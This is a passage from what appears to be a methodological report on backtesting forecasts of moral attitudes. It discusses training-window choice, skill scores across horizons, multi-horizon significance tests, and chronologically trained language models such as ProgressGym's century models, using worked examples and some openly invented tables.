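For the idealised General Social Survey, with 32 years left after training, the limit is eight years. Eight is borderline because only four eight-year windows fit end to end, and a tester who doesn't want to rely on the random-walk formula should stop at six. The World Values Survey has run since 1981, so with 20 years of training the limit is about six years, or roughly one wave. Testing sixteen-year forecasts would take 64 years of data after training, which the General Social Survey will not have until 2056. It will not have enough data to test thirty-year forecasts until 2112. Historical text covers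 a longer period, but in century-long steps it also gives few windows.

A tester with data from many countries could reasonably relax the rule if there is good evidence that shocks are mostly local. Low correlations between countries at two years are not enough evidence, because the correlations can be much higher at sixteen. The minimum of five effective windows applies to one test at one horizon, not to the best of several results.

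Beyond the limit, the tester can still publish every forecast with its origin, target date, outcome and error, along with the persistence forecast's error and the effective number of windows. From one window, the tester can fairly say that the trend forecast made in 1992 came closer to the 2022 result than the persistence forecast did. Neither a significance test nor an average over 63 questions can justify the broader claim that the trend forecast has skill at thirty years.

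One long window can also expose false confidence, for example if the outcome lies far outside a predictor's 99% interval.

Some assumptions behind a long-range forecast are testable at shorter horizons. For example, a forecast for 2050 based on generational replacement assumes that people largely keep their views as they age. A tester can check this by tracking birth cohorts over six or eight years from several origins. If people's views don't hold steady, the forecast is already doubtful. Even if they do, the forecast depends on the pattern lasting another quarter of a century, and the tester should state that as an assumption.

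## Choosing between rolling and expanding training windows

Each time the tester moves the origin forward, they add newer surveys to the training data and have to decide whether to keep the old ones. With an **expanding training window**, the tester keeps them all, so the data run from the start of the series to the origin. With a **rolling training window**, the tester drops the oldest surveys so that the data always cover the same number of years.

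The table shows both procedures on the General Social Survey's question about same-sex relations, with a ten-year rolling window and forecasts four years ahead:

| Origin | Expanding window | Rolling window | Drift, expanding | Drift, rolling | Miss, expanding | Miss, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1973–1998 | 1988–1998 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 2008 | 1973–2008 | 1998–2008 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
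| 2018 | 1973–2018 | 2008–2018 | 1.01 | 1.84 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Both trend forecasts start from the same survey result and differ only in the drift they add to it. The expanding window did much better than the rolling window for forecasts starting in 1998 and 2018, and slightly worse for those starting in 2008.

This happened because the ten-year window that ended in 1998 covered an unusually fast rise, and over the next decade the rise slowed to about half that rate. Without that slowdown, an expanding window should have underestimated the drift, because it averages the years before about 1990, when opinion on this question hardly moved, with the fast change that followed.

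### Random error against bias

Suppose the drift changed by Δ points a year, b years before the origin, and the yearly shocks have variance s². Leaving survey error aside for now, a training window of n years that reaches back at least to the change estimates the current drift with

squared drift error = s²/n + (Δ × (n − b)/n)².

The first term is random error, which shrinks as the training window gets longer. The second is bias from the years before the change, which pull the estimate towards the old drift in proportion to their share of the window.

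Suppose the change came ten years ago and s = 1. A ten-year rolling window then contains no years from before the change, so its squared drift error is 1/10, or 0.10, whatever the size of Δ. A 40-year expanding window has a squared drift error of 0.025 + (0.75Δ)², which is 0.166 when Δ is 0.5 and 0.076 when Δ is 0.3. The two errors are equal when Δ is about 0.37.

The forecast multiplies the drift error by h, so at a horizon of ten years these squared errors grow a hundredfold, to 10 for the rolling window and to 16.6 and 7.6 for the expanding one. Future shocks add the same amount to the squared error of either forecast, 2 at two years and 10 at ten. When Δ is 0.5, the expanding window's total squared error is therefore 11% higher than the rolling window's at two years and 33% higher at ten.

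Survey error favours the longer training window, because errors in the first and last surveys distort a ten-year average more than a forty-year one. With a survey error of 1.5 points, as before, the break-even change in drift rises to 0.52 at a ten-year horizon and 0.71 at a two-year horizon.

The break on same-sex relations was about 1.5 points a year, far larger than that. But half of the 483 attitudes that Rosenfeld studied moved by less than 0.24 points a year overall. Although a low average can hide a rise followed by a fall, most of these attitudes probably never changed pace by half a point a year. If a tester has to use one procedure to backtest many moral questions, the expanding window is the safer choice.

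### After a recent break

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some of the data from before a break often gives better forecasts than discarding all of it. The older data help most when the break is small or recent, or when the series became noisier afterwards.

In the worked example, their formula gives s²/(2bΔ²) as the best share of pre-break years in the training window. When Δ is 0.5, that share is 20%, so the best window is 12.5 years long, and the squared drift error falls from 0.100 to 0.090. When Δ is 0.3, the best window is 22.5 years long, with an error of 0.072. When Δ is below about 0.26, the best window is all forty years.

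These gains over the better of the two simple procedures are small, and they require the tester to know when the break happened and how large it was. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, estimating the break and then calculating the best share generally produced slightly worse forecasts than just discarding the older data.

Just after a break, forecasters can't be sure that one has occurred. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, notes that statistical tests detect breaks only after a long lag, and therefore compares methods that don't need a break date. For US inflation after its break in the early 1980s, the other methods' forecast errors were 7.5% to 52.9% larger than the expanding window's.

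Forecasters of American views on same-sex relations now face this problem. In Gallup's polls, the share who call such relations morally acceptable was 40% in 2001, 60% in 2016, 71% in 2022 and 62% in 2026. The forecast depends heavily on where the training data begin:

| Training window | Drift (points a year) | Forecast for 2028 (%) | Forecast for 2036 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | −2.25 | 57.5 | 39.5 |
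| 2016–2026 | 0.20 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| 2001–2026 | 0.88 | 63.8 | 70.8 |

The forecasts differ by about 6 points in 2028 and 31 points in 2036. The four-year window gives the least believable drift, because most of the fall came in a single year and the forecast continues the fall for another decade. The 25-year window has the opposite weakness, since its forecast assumes the long-run rise will resume.

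### Compromises between old and recent data

One compromise is to keep all the data but give older years less weight. Another is to make a forecast from each of several training windows and average the results. This table gives the squared drift error for both compromises in the worked example, again without survey error:

| Method | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.3 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year rolling window | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
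| 40-year expanding window | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.166 | 0.588 |
| Each year weighted 10% less than the next | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.169 |
| Average over windows of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.094 | 0.267 |

Neither compromise is the worst method in any column. When Δ is 0.3, averaging beats the best single training window, whose error was 0.072, even though averaging doesn't require the tester to know anything about the break.

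Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, study a random walk whose drift changes. They prove that averaging forecasts from shorter training windows gives less bias than using one long window that starts before the break, and a lower squared error for all but the smallest breaks. When they forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock-market indices, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

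Down-weighting older years works about as well if the tester picks a good rate. But weighting each year 5% less than the next, instead of 10% less, nearly doubles the error in the last column, from 0.169 to 0.324.

The survey question on same-sex relations gives modest support for averaging the expanding-window and rolling-window forecasts. From 1998 on, nine origins have a survey exactly ten years before and another four years after. Their mean squared error is 14.3 for the expanding window, 15.2 for the ten-year rolling window, and 13.1 for the average. At a ten-year horizon, with six usable origins, the figures are 90.7, 87.6 and 81.2. Averaging helps partly because the two forecasts sometimes miss in opposite directions, as those made from 1998 and 2018 did. But the test windows overlap heavily, so these small differences could easily be luck.

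### Choosing the length by past performance

Pesaran and Timmermann also propose choosing the window length by how well each length has forecast past data. The tester sets aside the most recent part of the training data, a quarter in their simulations, and forecasts it using training windows of various lengths. The tester then uses the length with the lowest squared error to make the real forecast. Every step has to use only data from before the forecast origin, or the choice of length will leak information about the outcome into the forecast.

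In simulated series of 100 observations with no break, this procedure raised the squared error by 3% compared with an expanding window. When a large break came halfway through, it cut the error by 51%. Averaging over window lengths also raised the error by 3% without a break, and cut it by 45% with a large one. After a small break, both methods cut the error by about 17%.

On real data the benefit is less clear. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, tested eight ways of choosing the training window on 210 quarterly US economic series. Average errors ranged from 0.5% lower to 3.7% higher than when using all the data. Pesaran and Timmermann's procedure had an average error 1.7% higher. The best result came from Hirano and Wright's own variant, which averages over the possible starting dates, weighted by past performance, instead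 of choosing one.

One of the eight was a method from *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2017) that looks for the window length that minimises the expected squared error. It did well in the paper's simulations, but on the 210 series its average error was 0.3% higher than the error from using all the data.

A simpler rule is to switch to whichever window, rolling or expanding, has forecast better recently. Feng, Zhang and Wang (2024) found in *Out-of-sample volatility prediction* that this rule forecast market volatility better than either window alone or the average of the two.

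Moral surveys provide too few past forecasts for any rule that chooses a training window's length by past accuracy to work well at long horizons. With 20 years of training data and a survey every second year, a ten-year window can be judged on only two past eight-year forecasts, whose test periods share six of their eight years. There are more two-year forecasts, but survey error makes the best window length depend on the horizon, so the length that does best at two years may not do best at eight. Averaging forecasts over a few window lengths fixed in advance is the better default.

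### Why the best of many lengths looks too good

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that a researcher who tries many training lengths and reports only the best result will too often find skill where none exists. Their example is exchange-rate forecasting, where published studies on monthly data have used lengths such as 93, 120 and 216 months.

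The same thing could easily happen with the survey question. When forecasting 2018 from 2014, the expanding window missed by 3.7 points, a 20-year window by 2.2, and a ten-year window by less than 0.1. A tester who published only the ten-year result would seem to have an almost perfect method. But when forecasting from 2006, the ten-year window missed by 7.9 points, slightly more than the expanding window's 7.1.

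Using one arbitrary window length is also risky, because a predictor may have real skill that shows up only at another length. Rossi and Inoue therefore recommend running the significance test at every length from 15% to 85% of the sample. The researcher then compares either the largest or the average test statistic with a threshold that accounts for testing many lengths. With this method, they found stronger evidence than earlier studies had that economic models can forecast exchange rates.

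Their thresholds assume a large sample, so they aren't safe to use for a survey with a dozen test windows. The tester can still choose one main training-window length, or an average over lengths, before seeing any scores, and report the results for the other lengths alongside it. If the predictor shows skill at only one length, luck is the most likely explanation.

### When a longer horizon also means less training data

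To compare horizons fairly, a tester may use the same target dates for all of them, so that forecasts at every horizon are tested on the same events. But a longer horizon then requires an earlier forecast origin, which leaves less training data in an expanding window.

Suppose a survey has run for 50 years and the target is its latest round. The table uses the earlier worked values, with a constant drift of 0.5 points a year:

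| Horizon (years) | Training data in the expanding window (years) | Skill, expanding window | Skill, ten years of training at every horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With the expanding window, skill falls by almost half between 20 and 40 years, even though the drift is constant. A tester could wrongly conclude that the drift changes over time, because a changing drift also lowers skill at long horizons. When every horizon has the same amount of training data, skill keeps rising.

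The problem is small in Strimling and colleagues' backtest, which had a target date of 2018. A question first asked in 1972 would have 44 years of data before the 2016 origin and 38 before the 2010 origin. A question first asked in 1988 would have 28 and 22 years, so shocks would add about 27% more variance to its estimated drift at the longest horizon than at the shortest.

The remedy is to vary the horizon and the training length separately, using the same target dates throughout. Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, did this with census data for 2,482 US counties, forecasting each census from 1960 to 2000. These are the average errors, in per cent of the actual population, when Rayer extended each county's past growth in a straight line:

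| Horizon (years) | 10 years of training | 20 years of training | 30 years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| 30 | 32.8 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

For a given training length, the error roughly triples as the horizon grows from 10 to 30 years (down each column). Training length has a much smaller effect, never more than about 7% (across each row). Twenty years of training did best at every horizon, which counts against a common recommendation to make the training period as long as the horizon. Averaging the forecasts from all three training lengths did slightly better still, with errors of 9.6%, 18.8% and 30.1%.

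Training length mattered far more when Rayer assumed a constant percentage growth rate. At a 30-year horizon, the average error was about 58% with 20 years of training and nearly 4,500% with 10 years, because a few counties had grown very fast for a decade and the forecast compounded that growth. Short training windows may also do worse on opinion surveys than in Rayer's table, because surveys have sampling error, which a census does not, and it distorts the estimated growth.

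For the idealised General Social Survey, which starts in 1972, every target date from 2000 onwards allows 20 years of training data at horizons of up to eight years. A tester can therefore compare those horizons using a 20-year rolling window for all of them. The expanding window's scores are also worth publishing, because they are closer to what a forecaster with all the available data would have achieved.

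### Training windows in language models

A language model's training text is in effect an expanding window, because developers usually add new text without discarding the old. The model may still give more weight to recent years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tenses a model chooses for different dates to infer which year it treats as the present. Across 13 models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. The inferred year also changed when the mix of text changed between stages of training, so two models with the same cutoff may weight the past differently.

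Verb tense is a poor guide to moral attitudes, though, and the models that Saha and colleagues tested often gave outdated survey answers when the prompt named no year. Old text may therefore do more harm in a language model than old surveys do in a fitted line. The line starts from the latest survey result, so older surveys can distort only its slope, whereas old text can also distort a language model's estimate of what people believe now.

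Putting the latest survey result in the prompt should reduce this problem. The tester can also give the model ten years of results in one prompt and the whole series in another, and compare the forecasts. But this changes only the survey data in the prompt, not the text the model was trained on.

A true rolling window requires training a new model. A modern model fine-tuned on text from one period has already learned from text outside that period, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does not count such a model as having a real cutoff.

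Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models, each on a single year of web text. Every model got the same amount of text, to separate the effect of the text's age from that of its quantity. The models predicted text from nearby years best and did worse as the gap widened, especially when the test text was newer than the training text. This is a reason to prefer recent text, but predicting words is a different task from forecasting moral change, and a single year of text contains little direct evidence of a trend.

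Models built for backtesting mostly use expanding windows. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes 26 versions of a model, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, trained on text added year by year. *SciTBERT* (2026) likewise describes yearly models, each trained on all the scientific, patent and web text in the corpus up to that year.

Such models avoid leakage, but they again make it hard to separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the training data. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, language skills improved as the models trained on more text, and a large source of high-quality web text was available only from 2013. If a tester forecasts 2024 opinion with both the 2004 and 2022 versions, the 20-year forecast may be worse partly because it comes from a weaker model.

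A developer can prevent this by training every version on the same amount of text of similar quality. A tester who can't retrain the models can also compare them at a two-year horizon, using the 2004 version to forecast 2006 and the 2022 version to forecast 2024. If the older version does worse across many questions at two years, the tester should not attribute all of its error at twenty years to the horizon.

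## Reporting skill at each horizon

A skill score depends on the training data, the number of windows and the benchmark as well as on the horizon, so a tester should publish these alongside the score, in a table with one row per horizon. The table below does this for an invented predictor that adjusts the trend in past surveys using newspaper articles. The tester runs it on 40 moral questions in the idealised General Social Survey, with a round every second year from 1972 to 2024. Each question has the same drift (0.5 points a year), shocks and survey error as in the earlier worked example.

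| Horizon (years) | Effective horizon | Windows | Effective windows | Training (years) | Persistence MSE | Trend MSE | Predictor MSE | Skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 10.2 | 20 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 0.23 | 0.02 to 0.44 |
| 8 | 7 | 13 | 5.1 | 20 | 28.5 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.70 |
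| 16 | 15 | 9 | 2.1 | 20 | 84.5 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 0.51 | Too few windows |
| 30 | 29 | 2 | 1.1 | 20 | 259.5 | 96.4 | 130.0 | 0.50 | Too few windows |

The effective horizon is a year shorter than the stated one because the newspaper archive runs a year past each origin. In the worked example, the random shift in opinion during that year has a variance of 1, so articles that fully revealed it would cut the MSE by 1. At the four-year horizon, the predictor's MSE is 0.8 lower than the trend forecast's, and the extra articles could account for that whole difference.

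Training length is the same in every row because the tester used a rolling window. With an expanding window, it would range from 20 to 50 years at the two-year horizon and from 20 to 44 years at the eight-year horizon.

The persistence error shows how much change there was to predict, and the trend error shows whether the predictor improves on a straight line. At 16 years the predictor's skill is 0.51, but the trend forecast has a lower error, so the newspaper adjustment made the forecasts worse. Readers would miss this if the tester published only skill.

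To calculate the interval, the tester averages the squared errors over the 40 questions in each window, then works out

u = predictor's squared error − (1 − skill) × persistence forecast's squared error.

These values of u average zero. If V is their long-run variance, estimated as for the Diebold-Mariano test, and M is the number of windows, the interval is roughly

skill ± t × √(V/M) / persistence MSE,

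where t is the test's 5% threshold, here 2.13 at two years and 2.78 at four and eight. Averaging over questions first keeps their shared shocks in the estimate. The intervals in the table assume that errors on different questions correlate at 0.05, which makes the 40 questions worth about 14. If they correlated at 0.2, the eight-year interval would stretch from −0.06 to 0.90.

### What each score hides

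Suppose that over some horizon, 90 of 100 moral positions move by one point, half of them up and half down, and the other ten move by 15 points. For each of those ten, a predictor forecasts a 7.5-point change in the right direction. For the other 90, it forecasts a four-point change in the right direction half the time and a two-point change in the wrong direction half the time, so it always misses by 3 points.

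| Score | "No change" | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 23.4 | 13.7 | Skill of 0.41 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.4 | 3.5 | Ratio of 1.44 |
| Positions on which it is closer | 90 | 10 | "No change" usually closer |
| Directions called correctly | None called | 55 of 100 | Little better than a coin |

The predictor scores well on squared error because the ten large moves make up 96% of the persistence forecast's MSE, and its gains there outweigh its false alarms on the other 90 positions. Without those false alarms, if it had forecast no change on the 90, its skill would have been 0.72 instead of 0.41. Readers can't see either fact from the 0.41 alone. A few large errors can also dominate the average across test windows at long horizons. In an analysis of forecasts on an electricity dataset, *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) reports that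 the median error stayed fairly stable as the horizon grew, while a few extreme misses sharply raised the MSE. A tester can catch this by publishing the median error next to the MSE.

Absolute errors have the opposite weakness, because they can give a forecaster no credit for knowing that a large change is possible. If every position had a one-in-ten chance of rising by 15 points and otherwise stayed still, a forecast of "no change" would have the lowest expected absolute error, while a forecast of a 1.5-point rise would have the lowest expected squared error. The choice also affects real results. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's forecasts for 16 survey questions had a skill of 0.49 on squared errors but 0.30 on absolute errors.

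Scores scaled by one-step changes, like the Forecasting Collaborative's, use the wrong benchmark for long horizons. The root mean squared scaled error in *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) is another such score. It divides the forecast's MSE by the average squared one-step change in past data, then takes the square root. At eight years in the invented table, "no change" would score √(28.5/7.5) = 1.95 and the predictor 1.48, so both are above 1 even though the predictor is clearly better. *Backtesting Without Peeking*, a teaching page, plots a similar score by horizon and marks 1 as the line where skill ends. That can work for seasonal data, because the benchmark repeats the value from a year earlier at every horizon up to a year. Moral surveys have no such seasonal pattern, so the tester should divide by the persistence error at the same horizon.

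Counting how often a predictor gets the direction of change right gives a one-point change the same weight as a 15-point change. If each survey has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two surveys has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the direction of a one-point change is mostly noise. The tester can count directions only where opinion moved by more than about four points, and report separately how often the predictor forecast a change that large and none occurred. Even then, a predictor that always extends the past trend may get most directions right, so the comparison should include one.

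A predictor may also give a probability for every possible outcome. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below that value, subtracts 1 if it was and 0 if it was not, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares over all values. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

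The "no change" benchmark needs a spread too. If changes follow a normal distribution around zero, a forecast centred on "no change" with the right spread has an expected CRPS 29% lower than a single-point forecast of "no change". A predictor could get this improvement without any information about which opinions will move or in what direction.

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, is easy to achieve when most positions barely move. In the example, a 90% interval of plus or minus 2 points around the last value would cover exactly 90 of the 100 outcomes and miss every large change. The interval score penalises these misses. For a 90% interval, it equals the interval's width plus 20 points for each point by which the outcome falls outside. But here the narrow interval and one of plus or minus 15 points have the same average score, 30, so the tester should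 still publish width and coverage separately, and give coverage for the positions that moved.

Good intervals and good central forecasts may also come from different models. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) compares models that forecast how a total divides into shares. At a six-month horizon, the model with the more accurate central forecasts had intervals that covered 56% of outcomes, compared with 75% for a competing model. That comparison uses only eight forecasts, two for each of four regions, which is a good reason to report the number of windows beside any score.

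### Keeping horizons comparable

Two rows of the table may differ because they cover different years. If the target date is fixed, forecasts at every horizon are scored against the same outcome, with the same survey error and any change of survey method. The forecasts then start from different surveys, and longer horizons have less training data, as described for expanding windows.

When all forecasts start from the same origin, every horizon shares the same starting survey and training data. The outcomes come from different years, however, so a burst of change ten years after the origin will appear only at horizons longer than ten years. Readers could mistake it for an effect of horizon length.

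With several windows per horizon, the tester can keep only the target dates that every horizon can forecast, so that all horizons are tested over the same years. For horizons of two, four and eight years in the idealised survey, these are the 13 dates from 2000 to 2024. The two-year forecasts are then made from 1998 to 2022 and the eight-year forecasts from 1992 to 2016, all with 20 years of training data. The tester could instead keep only the origins from which every horizon has an outcome, which are the 13 from 1992 to 2016. But the two-year forecasts would then stop at 2018, while the eight-year forecasts would run to 2024 and include the pandemic and the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations.

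Comparing horizons on a common set of windows leaves fewer windows to use. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) averages errors over eight horizons for each target year, so it drops any year with a missing horizon and keeps 33 years. For the idealised survey, adding a 30-year horizon to the common set would leave only two windows at every horizon. The tester should therefore build the common set only from horizons with enough windows, and use it to compare rows. The full set of windows still gives the best estimate for each row on its own.

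The rows also need to cover the same questions. A question first asked in 1988 can appear in the two-year row but not in the 30-year one, and newer questions may be about issues where opinion is changing faster.

### Why one pooled number misleads

Suppose the persistence forecast has an MSE of 8 at two years and 200 at twenty, and two predictors have these results:

| Horizon | Persistence MSE | A's MSE | B's MSE | A's skill | B's skill |
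|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 20 years | 200 | 220 | 160 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both, from pooled MSE | 104 | 112.8 | 84.4 | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Both, average of the two skills | | | | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Pooling the errors makes B look much better than A, but averaging the skills puts A ahead. Pooled skill is the average of the skills at each horizon, weighted by persistence MSE. The 20-year horizon gets 96% of the weight, so A's good short-range forecasts barely affect its pooled skill.

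Averaging the skills gives each row the same weight, but the result depends on which rows the tester includes. If the tester added an 18-year horizon with the same skills as the 20-year one, B's average would rise to 0.10 and A's would fall to 0.03, even though neither predictor had changed.

A is the better choice for a two-year forecast and B for a twenty-year one, so neither average is much use to someone who needs a forecast. Rankings often depend on the horizon in this way. In *ModelRadar* (2025), which compares forecasting methods on monthly and quarterly data, two classical methods were the most accurate one step ahead, while a neural network did best at the longest horizon (twelve months or four quarters).

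### How far ahead a forecast contains information

Economists and meteorologists have proposed ways to summarise a whole curve, and these differ mainly in their benchmark. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, compare the best possible forecast at a short horizon j with the best possible forecast at a long horizon k:

predictability = 1 − (expected error at j / expected error at k).

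With squared errors and k set at ten years, the estimated predictability of US private investment is almost 80% one quarter ahead, 20% after a year, and essentially zero beyond two years. Predictability measures how quickly information about the future fades, which is different from skill. If an opinion follows a random walk with no drift, no predictor can beat "no change", so the best possible skill is zero at every horizon. Yet predictability is 1 − j/k, or 0.9 when j is two years and k is twenty. High predictability is therefore no evidence that a predictor improves on the latest survey.

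Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, compares a model's forecasts with a benchmark that always predicts the series' long-run average. Forecast content is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the benchmark's, and the content horizon is the point beyond which content is zero or negative. That horizon was about two quarters for growth in national output, and for inflation it was 24 months in Canada and 40 in the United States. Content can turn slightly negative at long horizons because the model has more quantities to estimate than the benchmark does, and each adds error.

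The long-run average is a poor benchmark for an opinion that has changed a lot. For the share of Americans who call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", almost any forecast near the latest value would beat the average since 1973. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) advise testing forecasts of the changes in such a series rather than its level. The benchmark is then the average change, or drift, which makes it a kind of trend forecast. For opinions that drift steadily, it is harder to beat than a forecast of "no change".

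Forecast skill also depends on the form of the variable. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, point out that inflation measured over a year typically has more forecast content than inflation measured over a month. Similarly, a share averaged over three survey rounds will usually be easier to forecast than the share in one round, so a table should not mix the two. Galbraith and Tkacz also found that many published economic forecasts went well past the content horizons they estimated.

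Breitung and Knüppel propose a formal test for the content horizon. The tester checks forecasts one step ahead, then two, and so on, and stops at the first horizon where they are not significantly informative. The last horizon to pass is the limit. For professional forecasts of output growth in large economies, the limit averaged two quarters.

This procedure assumes that once forecasts become uninformative at one horizon, they stay uninformative at longer ones. Skill against "no change" often violates this assumption, because it can start near zero and rise with the horizon. In the invented table, the procedure would stop at two years, where the interval includes zero, and would not test four and eight years, where the evidence is better.

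*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) compares forecasts from the European weather centre with a baseline, the range of weather at the same season in past years. The skill horizon is the point at which the forecast's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, is no longer significantly lower than the baseline's at the 99% level. Over 107 start dates, the horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at a given place and moment, and considerably longer for averages over wide areas or several days.

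The skill horizon varied with the score used. For a standard measure of pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, it was 17 days by the root mean squared error of a single forecast and 22 days by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the full ensemble. The horizon also depends on the number of forecasts tested, since a smaller advantage can be detected in a larger sample. A skill horizon for moral opinion, calculated in the same way from a dozen overlapping windows, would mostly reflect the shortage of data.

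A simpler check is whether the error column ever falls as the horizon grows. The expected error of the best possible forecast never does, because a forecaster closer to the target date has at least as much information. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) builds a test on this principle. If a predictor's MSE is lower at eight years than at six, the tester should look for an odd survey round or mismatched windows before concluding that the predictor handles short horizons badly. The check does not apply to skill, which can legitimately rise with the horizon.

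### Tests across several horizons

Reporting only the best of five horizons can make luck look like skill, and significance tests do not prevent this multiple-testing error. If a worthless predictor has a 5% chance of a false positive at each horizon, and the horizons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The best score is also too high on average. If true skill is zero at every horizon, the largest of five independent estimates with standard errors of 0.1 will average about 0.12.

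Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, notes that a wrong model can by chance beat even the true one at some horizon, and proposes testing all horizons together. "Uniform" superiority means one forecast is better at every horizon. "Average" superiority allows better results at some horizons to offset worse ones at others, so the tester must choose how much weight each horizon gets. In the pooling example, the weights determine whether A or B is better on average, and neither is uniformly better than the other or than "no change".

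To test for uniform superiority, Quaedvlieg calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic at each horizon and takes the smallest. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that the original threshold is far too low. Quaedvlieg derives it by assuming that the two forecasts are equally good at every horizon, in which case the smallest of many statistics will usually be negative. But a forecast can be much better at nine horizons and no better at the tenth. The smallest statistic then almost always comes from the tenth, and it will often exceed the low threshold by chance.

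The correction is to compare the smallest statistic with the ordinary one-sided threshold, 1.645 at the 5% level, so the predictor has to pass the usual test at every horizon. Quaedvlieg had found significant results on two economic series for every range of horizons up to 24 months. When Monschang and colleagues rechecked both series, only the shortest range, up to two months, remained significant. Moral surveys provide so few windows that the tester should use the small-sample thresholds instead of 1.645.

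Other joint tests need more data than these surveys have. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) searches many periods and horizons for spells in which one forecast did better, and raises its threshold to account for the search. *Evaluating Forecasts at Multiple Horizons* extends the Diebold-Mariano test to several horizons and reports promising results mainly for large datasets. Quaedvlieg's tests also exclude forecasts from expanding windows.

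For a survey backtest, fixing the order of tests in advance is simpler. The tester could start at eight years, then move to four and then two, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, provided each test is reliable. The invented predictor would pass at eight and four years and fail at two. Starting at eight makes sense because skill should be larger there, although the tester has fewer windows in which to detect it.

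### Where the tested curve ends

On a chart, the tester should draw a solid line only through horizons with at least five effective windows. For the invented predictor, that line ends at eight years. The scores at 16 and 30 years can appear as separate points, labelled with their effective numbers of windows. Anything beyond 30 years is an extrapolation and should appear only as a dotted line with its assumption written beside it, such as "if the drift stays constant".

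Buizza and Leutbecher's forecasts ran for at most 32 days, so they put ">" before the number where skill lasted to the end of the available range. A tester could usefully do the same and write "> 8 years". This means that skill was still present at the longest well-tested horizon, but how much longer it lasts is unknown.

Skill at five years does not establish skill at fifty. Suppose an opinion rises by half a point a year for ten more years and then stops. Without noise, a trend forecast is exactly right at five years, while the persistence forecast misses by 2.5 points. At fifty years, the persistence forecast misses by 5 points and the trend forecast misses by 20, which gives the trend forecast a skill of −15.

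Smaller differences are also hard to detect in advance. In the earlier worked example, the trend forecast's skill at five years is 0.23 if the drift is constant and 0.12 if it wanders mildly (q = 0.1). At fifty years the figures are 0.68 and 0.27. The five-year gap of 0.11 is well within the uncertainty of the invented table's four-year result, so a tester could not tell from a short test which long-range curve to expect.

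The adult population also changes over time. At the replacement rate given earlier, one adult in sixty a year, about one adult in twelve is new after five years and five in six are new after fifty. A five-year test therefore mostly measures whether a predictor can anticipate changes among people who are already adults, while a fifty-year forecast depends largely on the views of people who are not yet adults.

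Uncertainty should normally keep growing beyond the horizons tested. After a correction for overconfidence based on three-year forecasts, GPT-4o's 80% interval for acceptance of same-sex relations is 22 points wide in both 2050 and 2100. In the worked model, yearly shocks alone would widen the interval by about 60% between those dates. A forecast of 80% acceptance can be too low by at most 20 points, but it can be too high by much more. A test of three-year forecasts can't show that uncertainty stops growing between 2050 and 2100.

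## Horizons of a century or more: historical text and language models

Books, laws and letters go back far enough to test a forecast a century ahead, while opinion surveys do not. ProgressGym, the benchmark that Qiu and colleagues built from such text, includes a task that involves forecasting the values of later centuries.

### How ProgressGym turns text into values

The collection holds about 1.8 million documents. Researchers can't survey people from past centuries, so Qiu and colleagues build models to stand in for them. They take Llama 3, a modern language model, and continue its training on text from a single century. They do this for each century from the 13th to the 21st, which gives nine models in each of two sizes.

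Each century model then answers a moral questionnaire of 5,104 items. One item is about whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Another describes a student who missed an assignment and could invent a family tragedy as an excuse. The answers are combined into scores on 19 dimensions, which together serve as the century's moral position. The dimensions cover moral rules such as not deceiving, concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and general worldviews.

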